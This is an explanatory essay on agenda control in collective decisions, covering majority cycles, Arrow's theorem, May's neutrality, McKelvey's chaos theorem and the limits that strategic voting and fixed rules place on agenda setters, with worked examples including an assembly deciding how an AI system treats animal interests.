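# Agenda control in collective decisions, and whether a deliberation can be designed to be neutral about its outcome

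## What is an agenda, and what would make a procedure neutral about its outcome?

Agenda control is the power to influence a collective decision by choosing what the group votes on and how. An agenda consists of the issues a group considers, the options on each issue, and the order and grouping in which members vote on them. Whoever chooses any of these is an agenda setter, such as a committee chair, a parliamentary speaker, a ministry that commissions a citizens' assembly, or a company that drafts a questionnaire. The subject belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual votes or judgments into collective decisions. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began this field in eighteenth-century France.

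People who organise public deliberations often want a process that leaves the answer entirely to the participants. Whether such a process is possible depends on how much the agenda alone can influence the answer. The question arises, for example, when an assembly sets norms for AI systems and somebody has to decide beforehand whether it will discuss animals or future people.

### Three powers of an agenda setter

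Whoever admits issues to the agenda exercises power before any vote. If a proposal fails or nobody raises the issue, the default applies, which usually means that existing practice continues. In *Deciding on what to decide*, Barberà and Gerber (2022) model a process in which some members first choose the agenda, and then all members vote only on the issues it contains. They found that essentially any set of issues can emerge as the agenda in equilibrium, meaning as a stable result of members acting strategically. They also found that a chair can manipulate a sequential voting rule to keep certain issues from reaching the floor. An issue's absence from an agenda is therefore poor evidence that members have no view on it.

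Once an issue is admitted, somebody lists the options. A group that can choose only between a ban and no regulation cannot choose a licensing scheme, however many members want one. The political scientist Nicholas Miller points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015) that doing nothing is almost always an option, even when nobody proposes it, so a single bill gives a legislature two alternatives.

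The remaining power is to order and group the votes. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes the two ways legislatures mostly do this. Under the amendment procedure, which the U.S. Congress and the British and Swedish parliaments use, members choose between two options by majority vote, then vote between the winner and the next option on the list, and so on. Under the successive procedure, common in continental Europe, members vote on the options one at a time and adopt the first that a majority prefers to everything still to come.

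How issues are grouped can matter as much as the order in which they are voted on. Miller shows this with abstract issues, but the same pattern can arise in a town council. Suppose three councillors are considering a library and a swimming pool. Ann wants both. Ben wants the library and opposes the pool, while Carla wants the pool and opposes the library. Ben and Carla each care more about stopping the project they oppose than about getting the one they want. If the council votes on each project separately, each passes by two votes to one. If the chair instead offers a choice between both projects and neither, Ben and Carla vote for neither and the package fails, even though nobody's views have changed.

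### A cycle among three members

Suppose three members of an assembly must choose how an AI system should treat the interests of animals when a user's request affects them. The system could never raise those interests (N), raise them if the user asks (L), or always weigh them (F). The first member wants the system to stay out of the matter as far as possible and ranks the options N, L, F. The second favours restraint but thinks silence would be worst, and ranks the options L, F, N. The third wants the interests weighed fully or not at all, and ranks the options F, N, L.

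When the options are compared two at a time, the first and third members prefer N to L, the first and second prefer L to F, and the second and third prefer F to N. Each option therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, always by two to one, a pattern called a majority cycle. Condorcet published the discovery in 1785. Kenneth Arrow set out the same pattern in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), and suggested disarmament, cold war and hot war as the kind of alternatives a community might face. He added that deliberative bodies in practice decide by successive two-way comparisons, and he thought the cycle could be seen in how recent Congresses had dealt with federal aid to schools.

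With three options there are three ways to arrange a pair of two-way votes, depending on which option waits.

| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N against L | N | N against F | F |
| L against F | L | L against N | N |
| F against N | F | F against L | L |

The option held back until the last vote always wins. Each option loses to exactly one of the other two, and the one that would beat the last option has already been eliminated in the first vote. A chair who wants F therefore only has to schedule N against L first. Both votes are honest majority decisions, and a member who looked at either one alone would find nothing to object to.

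A chair who cannot change the order of the options could do as well by removing one from the list. Without F the assembly chooses N, without N it chooses L, and without L it chooses F. Under the successive procedure, putting an option first has the same effect here as removing it. No option is the favourite of two members, so the first is voted down and the assembly then chooses between the other two.

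So far the members have voted sincerely, each backing the side they prefer at every step without regard to later votes. Strategic voting, also called sophisticated voting, means choosing each vote for its effect on the final result. When N meets L first and the winner meets F, the first member can see that N would beat L but then lose to F, the outcome this member likes least. By voting for L instead of N, a personal favourite, the first member secures L, which goes on to beat F. Miller notes that, for this kind of agenda, a late place in the order helps an option when voters are sincere and hurts it when they are strategic. The order still matters under strategic voting in this example, because the three orders produce three different results, though each order leads to a different result than it did under sincere voting. Strategic voting also requires members to know one another's preferences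 well enough to predict the later votes.

One member's change of mind can remove the cycle. If the third member decides that a limited rule is better than none, changing their ranking from F, N, L to F, L, N, then L beats both N and F. An option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote is a Condorcet winner. Under the amendment procedure with sincere voters, it wins in any order, because it must enter at some point and no other option can then defeat it. The chair therefore can't change the outcome by choosing the order. Under the successive procedure, however, Bredereck and colleagues show that sincere voting guarantees victory to a Condorcet winner only if it occupies one of the last two places in the order.

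Bredereck and colleagues tested both procedures on real-world voting data to see whether some order of votes would make a given alternative win, and found that such control was typically impossible. That is good reason not to treat the three-member assembly as typical of committees. But their test concerned the order of votes over a fixed list. A chair who decides which options are listed can influence the outcome even when there is no cycle. In the amended example, a chair who keeps L off the list still gets F, since F beats N.

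### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no method of combining members' rankings, whether or not it uses two-way votes, can meet five requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out these requirements in their now standard form. The method must work for any rankings members might have. It must produce a group ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must agree. There must be no one person whose strict preferences always prevail. Finally, the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how members rank those two.

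Two-way majority voting fails by producing cycles. The Borda count, under which each option earns points according to its place in each member's ranking, never cycles, but it breaks the last requirement, because moving a third option up or down can alter the comparison between the other two. (In the three-member assembly it would give N, L and F the same score.)

The theorem bears on agendas because it requires collective rankings to be free of cycles, although it includes no chair or order of votes. Arrow later defended that requirement by arguing that it makes a collective choice independent of the path by which the group reaches it, and the economist Charles Plott defined this idea precisely in 1973. In his test, a group divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners. The method is path independent if the initial division does not affect the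 final choice. Majority voting in the example fails this test. If the group starts with the pairs N–L and L–F, the winners are N and L, and N then beats L. If it starts with N–F and L–F, the winners are F and L, and L then beats F.

Path independence needs slightly less than a full group ranking. Strict preferences must carry over, so that a group that strictly prefers A to B and B to C also strictly prefers A to C, but ties need not. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if only the ranking requirement is relaxed in this way and the others are kept, there must be some set of members who get their way whenever they agree, and any one of them can block a strict group preference opposite to their own.

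None of this shows that a particular group has cyclical preferences. Arrow wrote in 1950 that some patterns of individual preference produce the paradox, but that it need not occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem to prove populist democracy impossible, whereas the economist Amartya Sen concluded that good collective choices need more information than rankings contain.

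### Three meanings of neutrality

An organiser who promises a neutral process could mean at least three things, and a process may be neutral in one sense but not in another.

Neutrality between labels is the technical sense. It comes from the mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. For a choice between two options, write each vote as +1 or −1 and let *f* be the rule that turns the votes into a decision. The rule is neutral if

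*f*(−*v*₁, …, −*v*ₙ) = −*f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ).

In words, if every voter changes sides, so does the result. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that combines this property with three others: it covers every possible combination of votes, it gives the same result no matter who cast which vote, and a shift of votes towards an option never hurts that option and always breaks a tie in its favour. A rule that requires two-thirds to change the status quo is not neutral in May's sense, since the status quo can win with just over a third of the votes. There can be good reasons to favour one side, as a criminal jury does when it presumes innocence.

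Impartiality is a matter of the organiser's aims. An impartial organiser does not set the agenda in order to get a favoured answer.

A design is outcome-neutral if the same participants with the same views would reach the same result under every permitted agenda. When someone asks whether a deliberation can leave the answer entirely to its members, they are asking about this kind of neutrality.

In the assembly, the order of the votes can determine the outcome even when the organiser is impartial and each vote treats the options equally. Every two-way vote satisfies May's condition, so if the votes on N against L were reversed, L would win instead of N. Suppose an organiser with no preferred outcome takes the options in alphabetical order. L beats F, and then N beats L. With sincere voters, the assembly adopts a rule of silence about animals because of the alphabetical order. By contrast,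 a partisan chair cannot change the outcome when there is a Condorcet winner, members vote sincerely, and the chair's only power is to order the amendment votes.

A sequence of majority votes can also violate May's neutrality condition, even though each single vote satisfies it. Suppose N faces L first and the winner faces F. Under the members' original rankings, F wins. If the names N and F are then swapped in every member's ranking and the schedule stays the same, neutrality requires N to win. F still wins because of its place in the schedule. Miller argues more generally that procedures made up of successive majority votes violate neutrality because they favour options that enter late.

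No rule can pick a single winner here from the members' rankings alone while treating members and options equally. Suppose the options are renamed in a circle, so that N becomes L, L becomes F, and F becomes N. The three rankings turn into one another, so the assembly as a whole holds the same rankings as before. A rule that ignores who holds which ranking must therefore pick the same winner as before. But a rule that treats the options equally must now pick the option that the old winner was renamed to, which is a different one. No rule can do both, so something besides the rankings has to settle the matter, such as a voting order, a default, a chair's casting vote or a lottery.

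A lottery over the three options gives each the same chance whatever their order, but whoever lists the options can still influence the outcome. If the organisers draw lots only when majority voting produces a cycle, a setter who removes F before the process starts leaves a majority vote between N and L, which N wins.

A bad procedure can still be neutral about its outcome. If the first member decides alone, the assembly chooses N under every order of votes. If the rules permanently fix one agenda, the design passes trivially because they permit no change, although whoever wrote the rules may have settled the result. Applying the definition therefore requires checking which changes are permitted and what has been given up to make them harmless.

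The claim that nobody can design an outcome-neutral deliberation draws on several results, including Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem. It also draws on Richard McKelvey's theorem about how far a sequence of majority votes can move a group when policies differ on several dimensions, and on Franz Dietrich's theorems about how a group's yes-or-no judgments depend on the questions it answers. Other support comes from experiments and historical cases in which a change of agenda changed the decision. These results rest on different assumptions and concern different powers. For example, a proof about the order of votes does not show whether anyone could have kept the issue from coming to a vote.

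## Can whoever orders the votes obtain any result?

In the three-member assembly, the options lie on a scale from never raising animals' interests (N), through L, to always weighing them (F). The cycle arose because one member ranked the middle option, L, last. The other two members' rankings fit the scale, because each has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

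The economist Duncan Black built a theorem on this pattern in 1948. Suppose the options lie along one line. A voter has single-peaked preferences if, of any two options on the same side of the voter's favourite, the voter prefers the nearer one. If the number of voters is odd and all of them have single-peaked preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. For example, suppose five councillors with such preferences want to spend 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 million on roads. Spending 4 million beats any lower figure with the votes of the councillors who want 4, 7 and 9, and any higher figure with the votes of those who want 1, 2 and 4.

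A chair who can only reorder amendment votes therefore cannot stop sincere councillors from choosing 4. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, adds that majority preferences on such a line never cycle, so the order does not affect the result even when 4 is not on the list. The chair can still change the result by leaving 4 off the list.

The chair has much more power when policies vary along two or more dimensions. McKelvey's theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a chair who both writes and orders the proposals can lead a majority to any policy.

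### Why two dimensions rarely have an unbeaten policy

A council that sets separate budgets for parks and roads is choosing a point on a plane, with one budget measured along each axis. In the spatial model, every voter has an ideal point in such a space and prefers policies nearer to it. The simplest version uses straight-line distance, so policies a voter likes equally lie on a circle around their ideal point. In a vote between two policies, the line that cuts the segment between them in half at a right angle divides the voters, and each votes for the policy on their own side.

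On a plane, a policy can face challengers from every direction, and it survives only if no direction attracts a majority. The economist Charles Plott worked out in 1967 how much symmetry this takes. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, restate the result for a finite number of voters with smooth preferences, at most one of whom has an ideal point at the policy in question, *x*\*. No small change to *x*\* can win a majority if and only if one can pair off all the other voters so that, in each pair *a* and *b*,

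∇*U*ₐ(*x*\*) = −*k* ∇*U*_b(*x*\*), for some *k* > 0.

Here ∇*U* is the direction in which a voter's satisfaction rises fastest, so the two voters in each pair want to move the outcome in exactly opposite directions. When voters care only about how far the outcome is from their ideal point, the ideal points of each pair must lie on a straight line through *x*\*, on opposite sides of it. If the number of voters is odd, the unpaired voter's ideal point must be *x*\*.

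Five voters with ideal points at (0, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) meet the condition, and nothing beats (0, 0). If the fourth voter's ideal point moves slightly, to (0.2, 2), the policy (0.1, −0.005) beats (0, 0) by three votes to two, because it is closer to the ideal points of the second, fourth and fifth voters. Every other policy can also be beaten.

There are exceptions. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar show that if two of five voters share an ideal point, that point can be unbeaten even though the other three do not pair off. Miller notes that with four voters on a plane, an unbeaten policy always exists. But for most larger groups, Plott's condition requires a coincidence that small differences of opinion would destroy.

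### What McKelvey proved

Some theorists thought the resulting cycles would do little harm. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, the economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that cycles would generally occur only in small areas of the policy space, which prompted McKelvey to investigate. McKelvey published his results in 1976 in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*.

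The theorem applies to majority voting among at least three voters, in a space of at least two dimensions, when voters prefer policies nearer their ideal points. If every policy loses to some other policy, then for any two policies *x* and *y* there is a finite chain

*x* = θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …, θₘ = *y*

in which a majority prefers each policy to the one before it. McKelvey concluded that one could in theory design voting procedures that, "starting from any given point, will end up at any other point". The destination can even be Pareto-dominated, which means that some other policy is better for at least one voter and worse for none.

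### Six votes to a policy everyone dislikes

A committee of three shows how such a chain works. Dana, Emil and Greta must decide how much to change this year's budgets for parks and roads. Each proposal is written as (parks, roads), with both changes in millions. Dana wants no change, (0, 0). Emil wants two million more for parks, (2, 0). Greta wants one million more for parks and 1.73 million more for roads, (1, 1.73). Their ideal points form a triangle with sides of length 2. Every policy can be beaten by another, because Plott's condition for an unbeaten policy requires one member's ideal point to lie on the line between the other two, and here none does.

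The current proposal is (1, 0.58), the centre of the triangle, which lies 1.15 from each member's ideal point. The chair wants (4, 3), a much larger increase in both budgets. In a direct vote between the two, every member would vote against (4, 3).

The chair starts by drawing the line through Dana's and Emil's ideal points, which is the horizontal axis. The mirror image of (1, 0.58) across this line is (1, −0.58). Every point on the line is equally far from a policy and its mirror image, so Dana and Emil are indifferent between the two. If the chair instead proposes (1, −0.57), just short of the mirror image, the proposal is slightly closer to both of them, at a distance of 1.151 instead of 1.155. They vote for it and defeat Greta, who is now about twice as far from the policy.

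The next line joins Emil's and Greta's ideal points. It slopes, so the reflection takes a little more arithmetic. The point (1, −0.58) lies 1.155 from the line, and the direction straight towards the line is (0.866, 0.5). The mirror image lies twice that distance away in the same direction:

(1, −0.58) + 2.31 × (0.866, 0.5) = (3, 0.58).

Reflecting that point across the line between Greta and Dana gives (−1, 2.89), which completes one round of the triangle. The chair then starts again with Dana and Emil.

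| Vote | New policy | Votes in favour | Distance from Dana | Distance from Emil | Distance from Greta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.58) | – | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1 | (1, −0.58) | Dana, Emil | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| 2 | (3, 0.58) | Emil, Greta | 3.06 | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| 3 | (−1, 2.89) | Greta, Dana | 3.06 | 4.16 | 2.31 |
| 4 | (−1, −2.89) | Dana, Emil | 3.06 | 4.16 | 5.03 |
| 5 | (6, 1.15) | Emil, Greta | 6.11 | 4.16 | 5.03 |
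| 6 | (4, 3) | all three | 5.00 | 3.61 | 3.26 |

The first five rows after the start give exact mirror images, so the supporters' distances do not change. Each real proposal stops a hundredth of a unit short of the mirror image, so its supporters gain a little. These shortfalls hardly alter the route, because reflection preserves distances and each shortfall adds at most a hundredth of a unit to the gap between the real policy and the one in the table.

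By the fifth vote, the policy is so far from what the members want that all three prefer (4, 3) to it. They adopt (4, 3) unanimously, although all three preferred the original policy to it. The chair could have proposed (4, 3) after the fourth vote, when Emil and Greta would already have accepted it.

The chair can reach any other target by the same method. Two full rounds (six reflections) move any policy by (−3, 5.20), which is six units in a fixed direction. The chair can repeat the rounds until the policy is far enough out, then propose the target.

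The chair's power here comes mainly from writing the proposals. If the list had contained only (1, 0.58) and (4, 3), no order of votes could have made (4, 3) win. The theorem is compatible with what Bredereck and colleagues found for fixed lists, because McKelvey's agenda setter can add any intermediate proposal that helps.

### Larger groups

For any larger odd number of voters, Miller explains the theorem using median lines, which have no more than half the ideal points on either side. If the chair replaces a policy with one just short of its mirror image across a median line, everyone whose ideal point lies on the line or beyond it prefers the new policy, and they form a majority.

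When there is no unbeaten policy, the median lines do not all cross at one point. Miller draws the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them. Three median lines that just touch the circle form a triangle around it. Wherever the current policy is, at least one of those three lines has the policy and the circle's centre on the same side. Reflecting the policy across that line moves it further from the centre. By choosing the most distant such line each time, the chair can add about 4*r*² or more to the squared distance, where *r* is the circle's radius, and so can move the policy as far out as needed. Once the policy is further from the centre than the target by more than the circle's diameter, a majority prefers the target.

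If an odd-sized group does meet Plott's condition, with a single voter at the centre, majorities always agree with that voter. Every successful proposal then brings the policy closer to the centre, so no chain of votes can move it further away.

In even-sized groups of four or more with exactly one unbeaten policy, by contrast, a chain of majority votes leads to that policy from any starting point, even though it does not beat every alternative directly. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) prove this in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, again assuming sincere voters who care only about distance.

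Suppose four members have ideal points at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the default is (0.1, 0.1), and a tie leaves the default in place. The unbeaten policy is (0, 0), but a direct vote between it and the default ends in a two–two tie, so the default stays. If the chair first proposes (0.1, 0), that policy beats the default by three votes to one and then loses to (0, 0) by the same margin. The chair can therefore decide whether the default is replaced by scheduling one vote or two, so the procedure is not outcome-neutral even though an unbeaten policy exists.

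### Preferences that are not circular

Straight-line distance is a strong assumption that does not fit, for example, a member who cares ten times as much about a million for parks as about a million for roads. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, replaced it with much weaker conditions. Voters' preferences need only vary continuously from one policy to the next, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally. McKelvey proved that the majority cycle can then generally be expected to cover virtually the whole space, and that exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions at the cycle's boundary. Similar results hold for other voting rules under which one side always has the power to decide, however the voters split.

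In 1978 the political scientist Norman Schofield published a related theorem about chains in which the policy moves continuously instead of jumping. Many accounts treat the two results as a single "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem", but Miller warns that this confuses results with different consequences. In the triangle, Dana and Emil support a move towards the line between their ideal points, but once the policy reaches that line, any further step straight across it makes both of them worse off. The chair can get past the line only by jumping over it. Miller explains that in two dimensions a continuous path has to stay essentially within the Pareto set, the policies that are not Pareto-dominated. For this committee the Pareto set is the triangle, so a chair who could move the policy only continuously could not reach (4, 3).

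However, both approaches lead to the conclusion that cycles tend to be large, as Cohen and Matthews note in *Constrained Plott equilibria, directional equilibria and global cycling sets*, which relates the two.

Schofield and McKelvey also tried to establish how many dimensions a policy space needs before almost every set of preferences lacks an unbeaten policy. *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model* (Banks, 1995) showed that their proofs were incorrect and determined the dimensions that their method implies. *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* (Saari, 1997) then found the exact limits. Under majority rule, an unbeaten policy can survive small changes in preferences only in one dimension if the number of voters is odd, and in up to two if it is even. The error in the proofs does not affect the chain of votes in the triangle, because that example starts from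 a case with no unbeaten policy.

### What the chair needs

The chain works only if members vote sincerely. In the first vote, Dana supports a proposal that brings the policy about 0.004 closer to her ideal point, but by the end of the chain the policy is five units away from it. If she had foreseen the later votes, she would have had good reason to vote against the proposal.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) describes McKelvey's voters as myopic and gives an example that needs no geometry. One voter ranks four policies *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* from best to worst, another ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. If *z* is the default and the setter proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, each proposal passes by two votes to one. The group ends with *w*, although all three voters prefer *z*. The analysis changes if voters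 anticipate later proposals and vote strategically.

The chair must also be free to propose any policy, including one that changes both budgets at once. The fourth proposal in the example cuts roads by 2.89 million, which is impossible if the council spends less than that on them. Such a limit rules out this sequence of proposals, though another sequence may still lead to the same result.

The chair can obtain the result only if no one else makes a proposal at the wrong moment and the chair can end the voting. If any member could still propose (1, 0.58) after the sixth vote, it would win unanimously.

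The chair's power also depends on how many votes can be held. Six were enough for a committee of three with widely separated views. Miller shows that a single vote can move the policy away from the centre by at most the diameter of the circle that touches or crosses the median lines. If that diameter were 0.1, the chair would need at least 40 votes to move the policy four units outwards. This resolves an apparent paradox in the five-voter example, where a shift of 0.2 in one ideal point seems to turn an orderly group into one that a chair can lead anywhere. The theorem applies as soon as the symmetry breaks, but the chair may need a very long series of votes when the asymmetry is slight.

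Finally, the chair needs to know fairly precisely what everyone wants. Suppose Dana's real ideal point is (0, 0.1) instead of (0, 0). The proposal (1, −0.57) is then further from her ideal point than (1, 0.58) is, so she votes against it and the plan fails at the first vote. A chair who is unsure can stop further short of each mirror image. This gives supporters a clearer reason to vote in favour, but moves the policy less each time.

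### Why "chaos" is a misleading name

In his "chaos theorem", McKelvey proved that a chain of winning majority votes exists between any two policies. The proof doesn't give the probability that anyone will propose the steps in that chain, or that a group will stop at any particular point along it. Law & Liberty calls the theorem's name somewhat misleading because it suggests that majority voting produces random results, and notes that quite a few academics have read the theorem that way.

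In the budget example, the committee stays at (1, 0.58) if nobody proposes anything. If the chair controls the agenda and all the assumptions hold, it ends at (4, 3), which anyone who knows what the chair wants can easily predict. If members take turns making proposals, the theorem does not determine the result. Chains of majority votes can lead towards the centre as well as away from it, and one vote is enough to move back from (4, 3).

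Political scientists disagreed about how much followed from this. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that the results had become known by the phrase "anything can happen", and that some scholars believed they ruled out a science of politics. But Miller, writing more than thirty years later, observes that real decision processes appear to be quite predictable and stable. This is compatible with the theorem, since real groups may have chairs with less freedom, members who look ahead, or too little time for a long series of votes.

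## Do strategic voters and fixed rules restrain the agenda setter?

The six-vote plan for the parks and roads budget works only on members who never look ahead. If the chair had to announce all six proposals before the first vote, and Dana, Emil and Greta voted strategically, they would not end up with (4, 3). Research in the early 1980s explained why, and suggested that voters who look ahead can restrain an agenda setter. More recent research has found that much of this protection disappears if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote's result.

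### What a setter can reach with a fixed agenda

The example with four policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, makes the limit easier to see than the budget does. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, the published version of their 2022 working paper, give the setter a ranking as well as the three voters:

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
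| Setter | *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* |
| First voter | *z*, *w*, *x*, *y* |
| Second voter | *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* |
| Third voter | *y*, *z*, *w*, *x* |

The default is again *z*, the policy the setter likes least, and sincere voters would move from *z* to *y*, then to *x*, then to *w*. A majority also prefers *z* to *x*, a majority prefers *y* to *w*, and all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

Suppose the setter announces *y*, *x* and *w*, in that order, under the amendment procedure. Strategic voters reason backwards from the last vote. In the last vote, *w* can defeat *x* but neither *y* nor *z*, so accepting *x* in the second vote means ending with *w*. A majority would rather keep *y* or *z* than end with *w*, so it rejects *x*. The first vote is therefore a choice between *y* and *z* as the final outcome, and *y* wins.

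The setter does better by announcing *x* first and *y* second. If *x* passes, it then defeats *y*, and if *x* fails, *y* defeats *z*. Members therefore treat the first vote as a choice between *x* and *y*, and *x* wins with the support of the first two voters, even though a majority prefers *z* to *x*. The first voter likes *z* best but votes against it to avoid ending with *y*.

In this agenda *y* serves as a threat, because it beats the default but loses to *x*. The setter has no such threat to obtain *w*, because the only policy that beats *z* is *y*, and *y* also beats *w*. Social choice theorists say that *z* covers *w*, meaning that a majority prefers *z* to *w* and every policy that beats *z* also beats *w*.

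Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, argued that the way a legislature builds its agendas constrains majority decisions even when everyone acts strategically. In the 1984 published version, they showed that a setter who fixes an amendment agenda in advance can get strategic voters to adopt only policies that the default does not cover.

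The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers, which here are *x*, *y* and *z*. *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (McKelvey 1986) showed that, in a policy space, this set contains the results of three different processes: two candidates competing for a large electorate, members of a small committee cooperating, and legislators voting strategically on an agenda they form themselves. The choice between these institutions may therefore matter less than the chaos theorem suggests.

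But this protection depends on the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, the setter can propose *w*, then *x*, then *y*, and the first proposal to pass is adopted. If voters reject the first two, they will accept *y*, because *y* beats *z*. Rejecting *x* therefore leads to *y*, so a majority would accept *x*. Rejecting *w* leads to *x*, so the first and third voters accept *w*. All three voters foresee this, yet they adopt a policy that they all like less than the default.

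Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) objected more broadly in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that the theory had assumed pure amendment agendas, whereas real agendas, notably in Congress, often take other forms. When they allowed every type of agenda found in common parliamentary practice, the setter had more influence, even over strategic voters.

### How the yolk limits the setter

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, measured the setter's power in a policy space by the radius *r* of the yolk, the circle defined by the median lines. A larger radius means the group is further from having an unbeaten policy. A default at distance *d* from the yolk's centre can lose only to policies at most *d* + 2*r* from the centre. With a fixed amendment agenda and strategic voters, the final outcome can be at most *d* + 4*r* from the centre,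 because the setter needs a threat that beats the default and a target that beats the threat, and each step can add at most 2*r*.

In the budget example, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle. Its radius is 0.58 and the default lies at its centre, so a fixed agenda can't take strategic voters further than 2.31 from the centre. The chair's target, (4, 3), is 3.86 away and therefore out of reach. The formula gives only an outer limit. For three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, Feld and his co-authors found that reaching a target just under 4*r* from the centre takes at least three sincere votes, although the formula would allow two.

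Moving policy towards the centre is much easier. From any default, the setter can reach any policy closer to the centre in at most two votes, whether members vote sincerely or strategically.

Rules that seem minor can tighten the limits. Anglo-American parliamentary practice normally puts the default to the vote last, so the winner has to beat it directly, and the limit falls to *d* + 2*r*. Another rule might forbid proposals that differ too much from the current policy. Feld and colleagues work out a case in which the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal can move the policy more than 6 units. If the current policy is 2 units from the yolk's center, the next vote can still move it to a distance of 4, as it could without the rule. From a distance of 10, the next vote can move it only to 10.6, and from 30, only to 30.2.

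These limits protect a group more when its yolk is small. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion, and think it probably shrinks as a group adds members. If so, a large assembly would be harder to lead away from the centre than a committee of three.

### Voting on one issue at a time

Dividing a decision into parts provides a different kind of restraint. In 1979 Shepsle examined how legislatures use committees to divide the work, jurisdictions to assign subjects to them, and rules to govern how the full body may amend their proposals. Combined with members' preferences, these arrangements can produce a stable result where majority preferences alone would not. Shepsle called this a structure-induced equilibrium.

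Suppose the budget committee votes on parks and roads separately and allows no proposal that changes both. On parks, Dana, Greta and Emil want increases of 0, 1 and 2 million, so the median is 1 million. On roads, Dana and Emil want no increase and Greta wants 1.73 million, so the median is 0. The committee ends up adding 1 million for parks and nothing for roads, whichever budget it considers first, and no majority wants to change either budget alone. Emil and Greta would both prefer adding 1.3 million for parks and 0.2 million for roads, but nobody can propose that because it changes both budgets.

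The result still depends on how somebody defined the issues. The chair could ask the committee to decide first on the total increase and then on how much more parks should get than roads. The members' preferred totals are 0, 2 and 2.73 million, with a median of 2. Their preferred differences are 0, 2 and −0.73 million, with a median of 0. The committee now settles on (1, 1), so roads get an extra million that they would not have got before. Both divisions of the decision produce stability, and both seem reasonable. (Riker added the objection that members who dislike a result can try to change the rules that produced it.)

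A group can also take away the setter's monopoly on proposals. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, analysed groups in which any member can add an option and members anticipate what others will add later. If there is a Condorcet winner and the voting rule always selects it when it is on the list, every equilibrium list includes it. In the assembly on animals, after the third member changed their mind, a chair could obtain F by leaving L off the list. If members can add options, the second member adds L, and L wins.

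Open proposals narrow the possible outcomes even when there is no Condorcet winner. In *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, Banks (1985) had identified exactly which options strategic voters can choose under the amendment procedure, and found that these sometimes form only part of the uncovered set. Dutta and his co-authors showed that open agenda formation under that procedure leads to the same set of options. In the four-policy example, the set contains *x*, *y* and *z*, but not *w*, the policy a single setter wants.

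### A setter who waits for each result

Shepsle and Weingast's limit assumes that the setter announces every proposal before voting starts. But a committee chair can often see the result of one vote before deciding what to propose next. Ali and colleagues call this real-time agenda control. It gives the setter more flexibility but takes away the power to make binding threats, since nobody will believe the setter would later make a proposal against its own interests. It was not obvious which effect would be greater.

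In the four-policy example, suppose everyone knows there are three rounds. In each round the setter makes a proposal, and the winner of the vote becomes the default for the next round. The policy that wins the third vote takes effect.

In the last round, voters simply compare the proposal with the default. The setter proposes the policy it most prefers among those that can pass. This is *y* if the default is *z*, *x* if the default is *y*, and *w* if the default is *x*. If the default is *w*, the setter leaves it in place.

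Now suppose two rounds remain and the default is *z*. If voters reject a proposal to adopt *y*, the default stays *z* and the last round ends with *y*. If they accept it, the default becomes *y* and the last round ends with *x*. The first and second voters prefer *x* to *y*, so they accept. If the default is *y* instead and the proposal is *x*, rejecting it leads to *x* in the last round, while accepting it leads to *w*. The first and third voters prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept.

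With all three rounds remaining and *z* as the default, voters will end with *x* if they reject *y* and with *w* if they accept it. The first and third voters again prefer *w* to *x*, so *y* passes.

| Default | Result with one round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |
| *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

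The group therefore adopts *y*, then *x*, then *w*, the same sequence that works on sincere voters, even though these voters know where it leads. In the second round, the third voter helps to replace *y*, their first choice, with *x*, their last. Voting for *y* would not save it, because the setter would propose *x* again in the last round and win. The setter could even get *w* passed in the first round, because the voters know that rejecting it leads to *x*.

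When the same three proposals were fixed in advance, the result was *y*, because voters who rejected *x* in the second round knew that the next proposal would be *w*, which they could also reject. A setter with real-time control can instead respond to the rejection with a better-chosen proposal.

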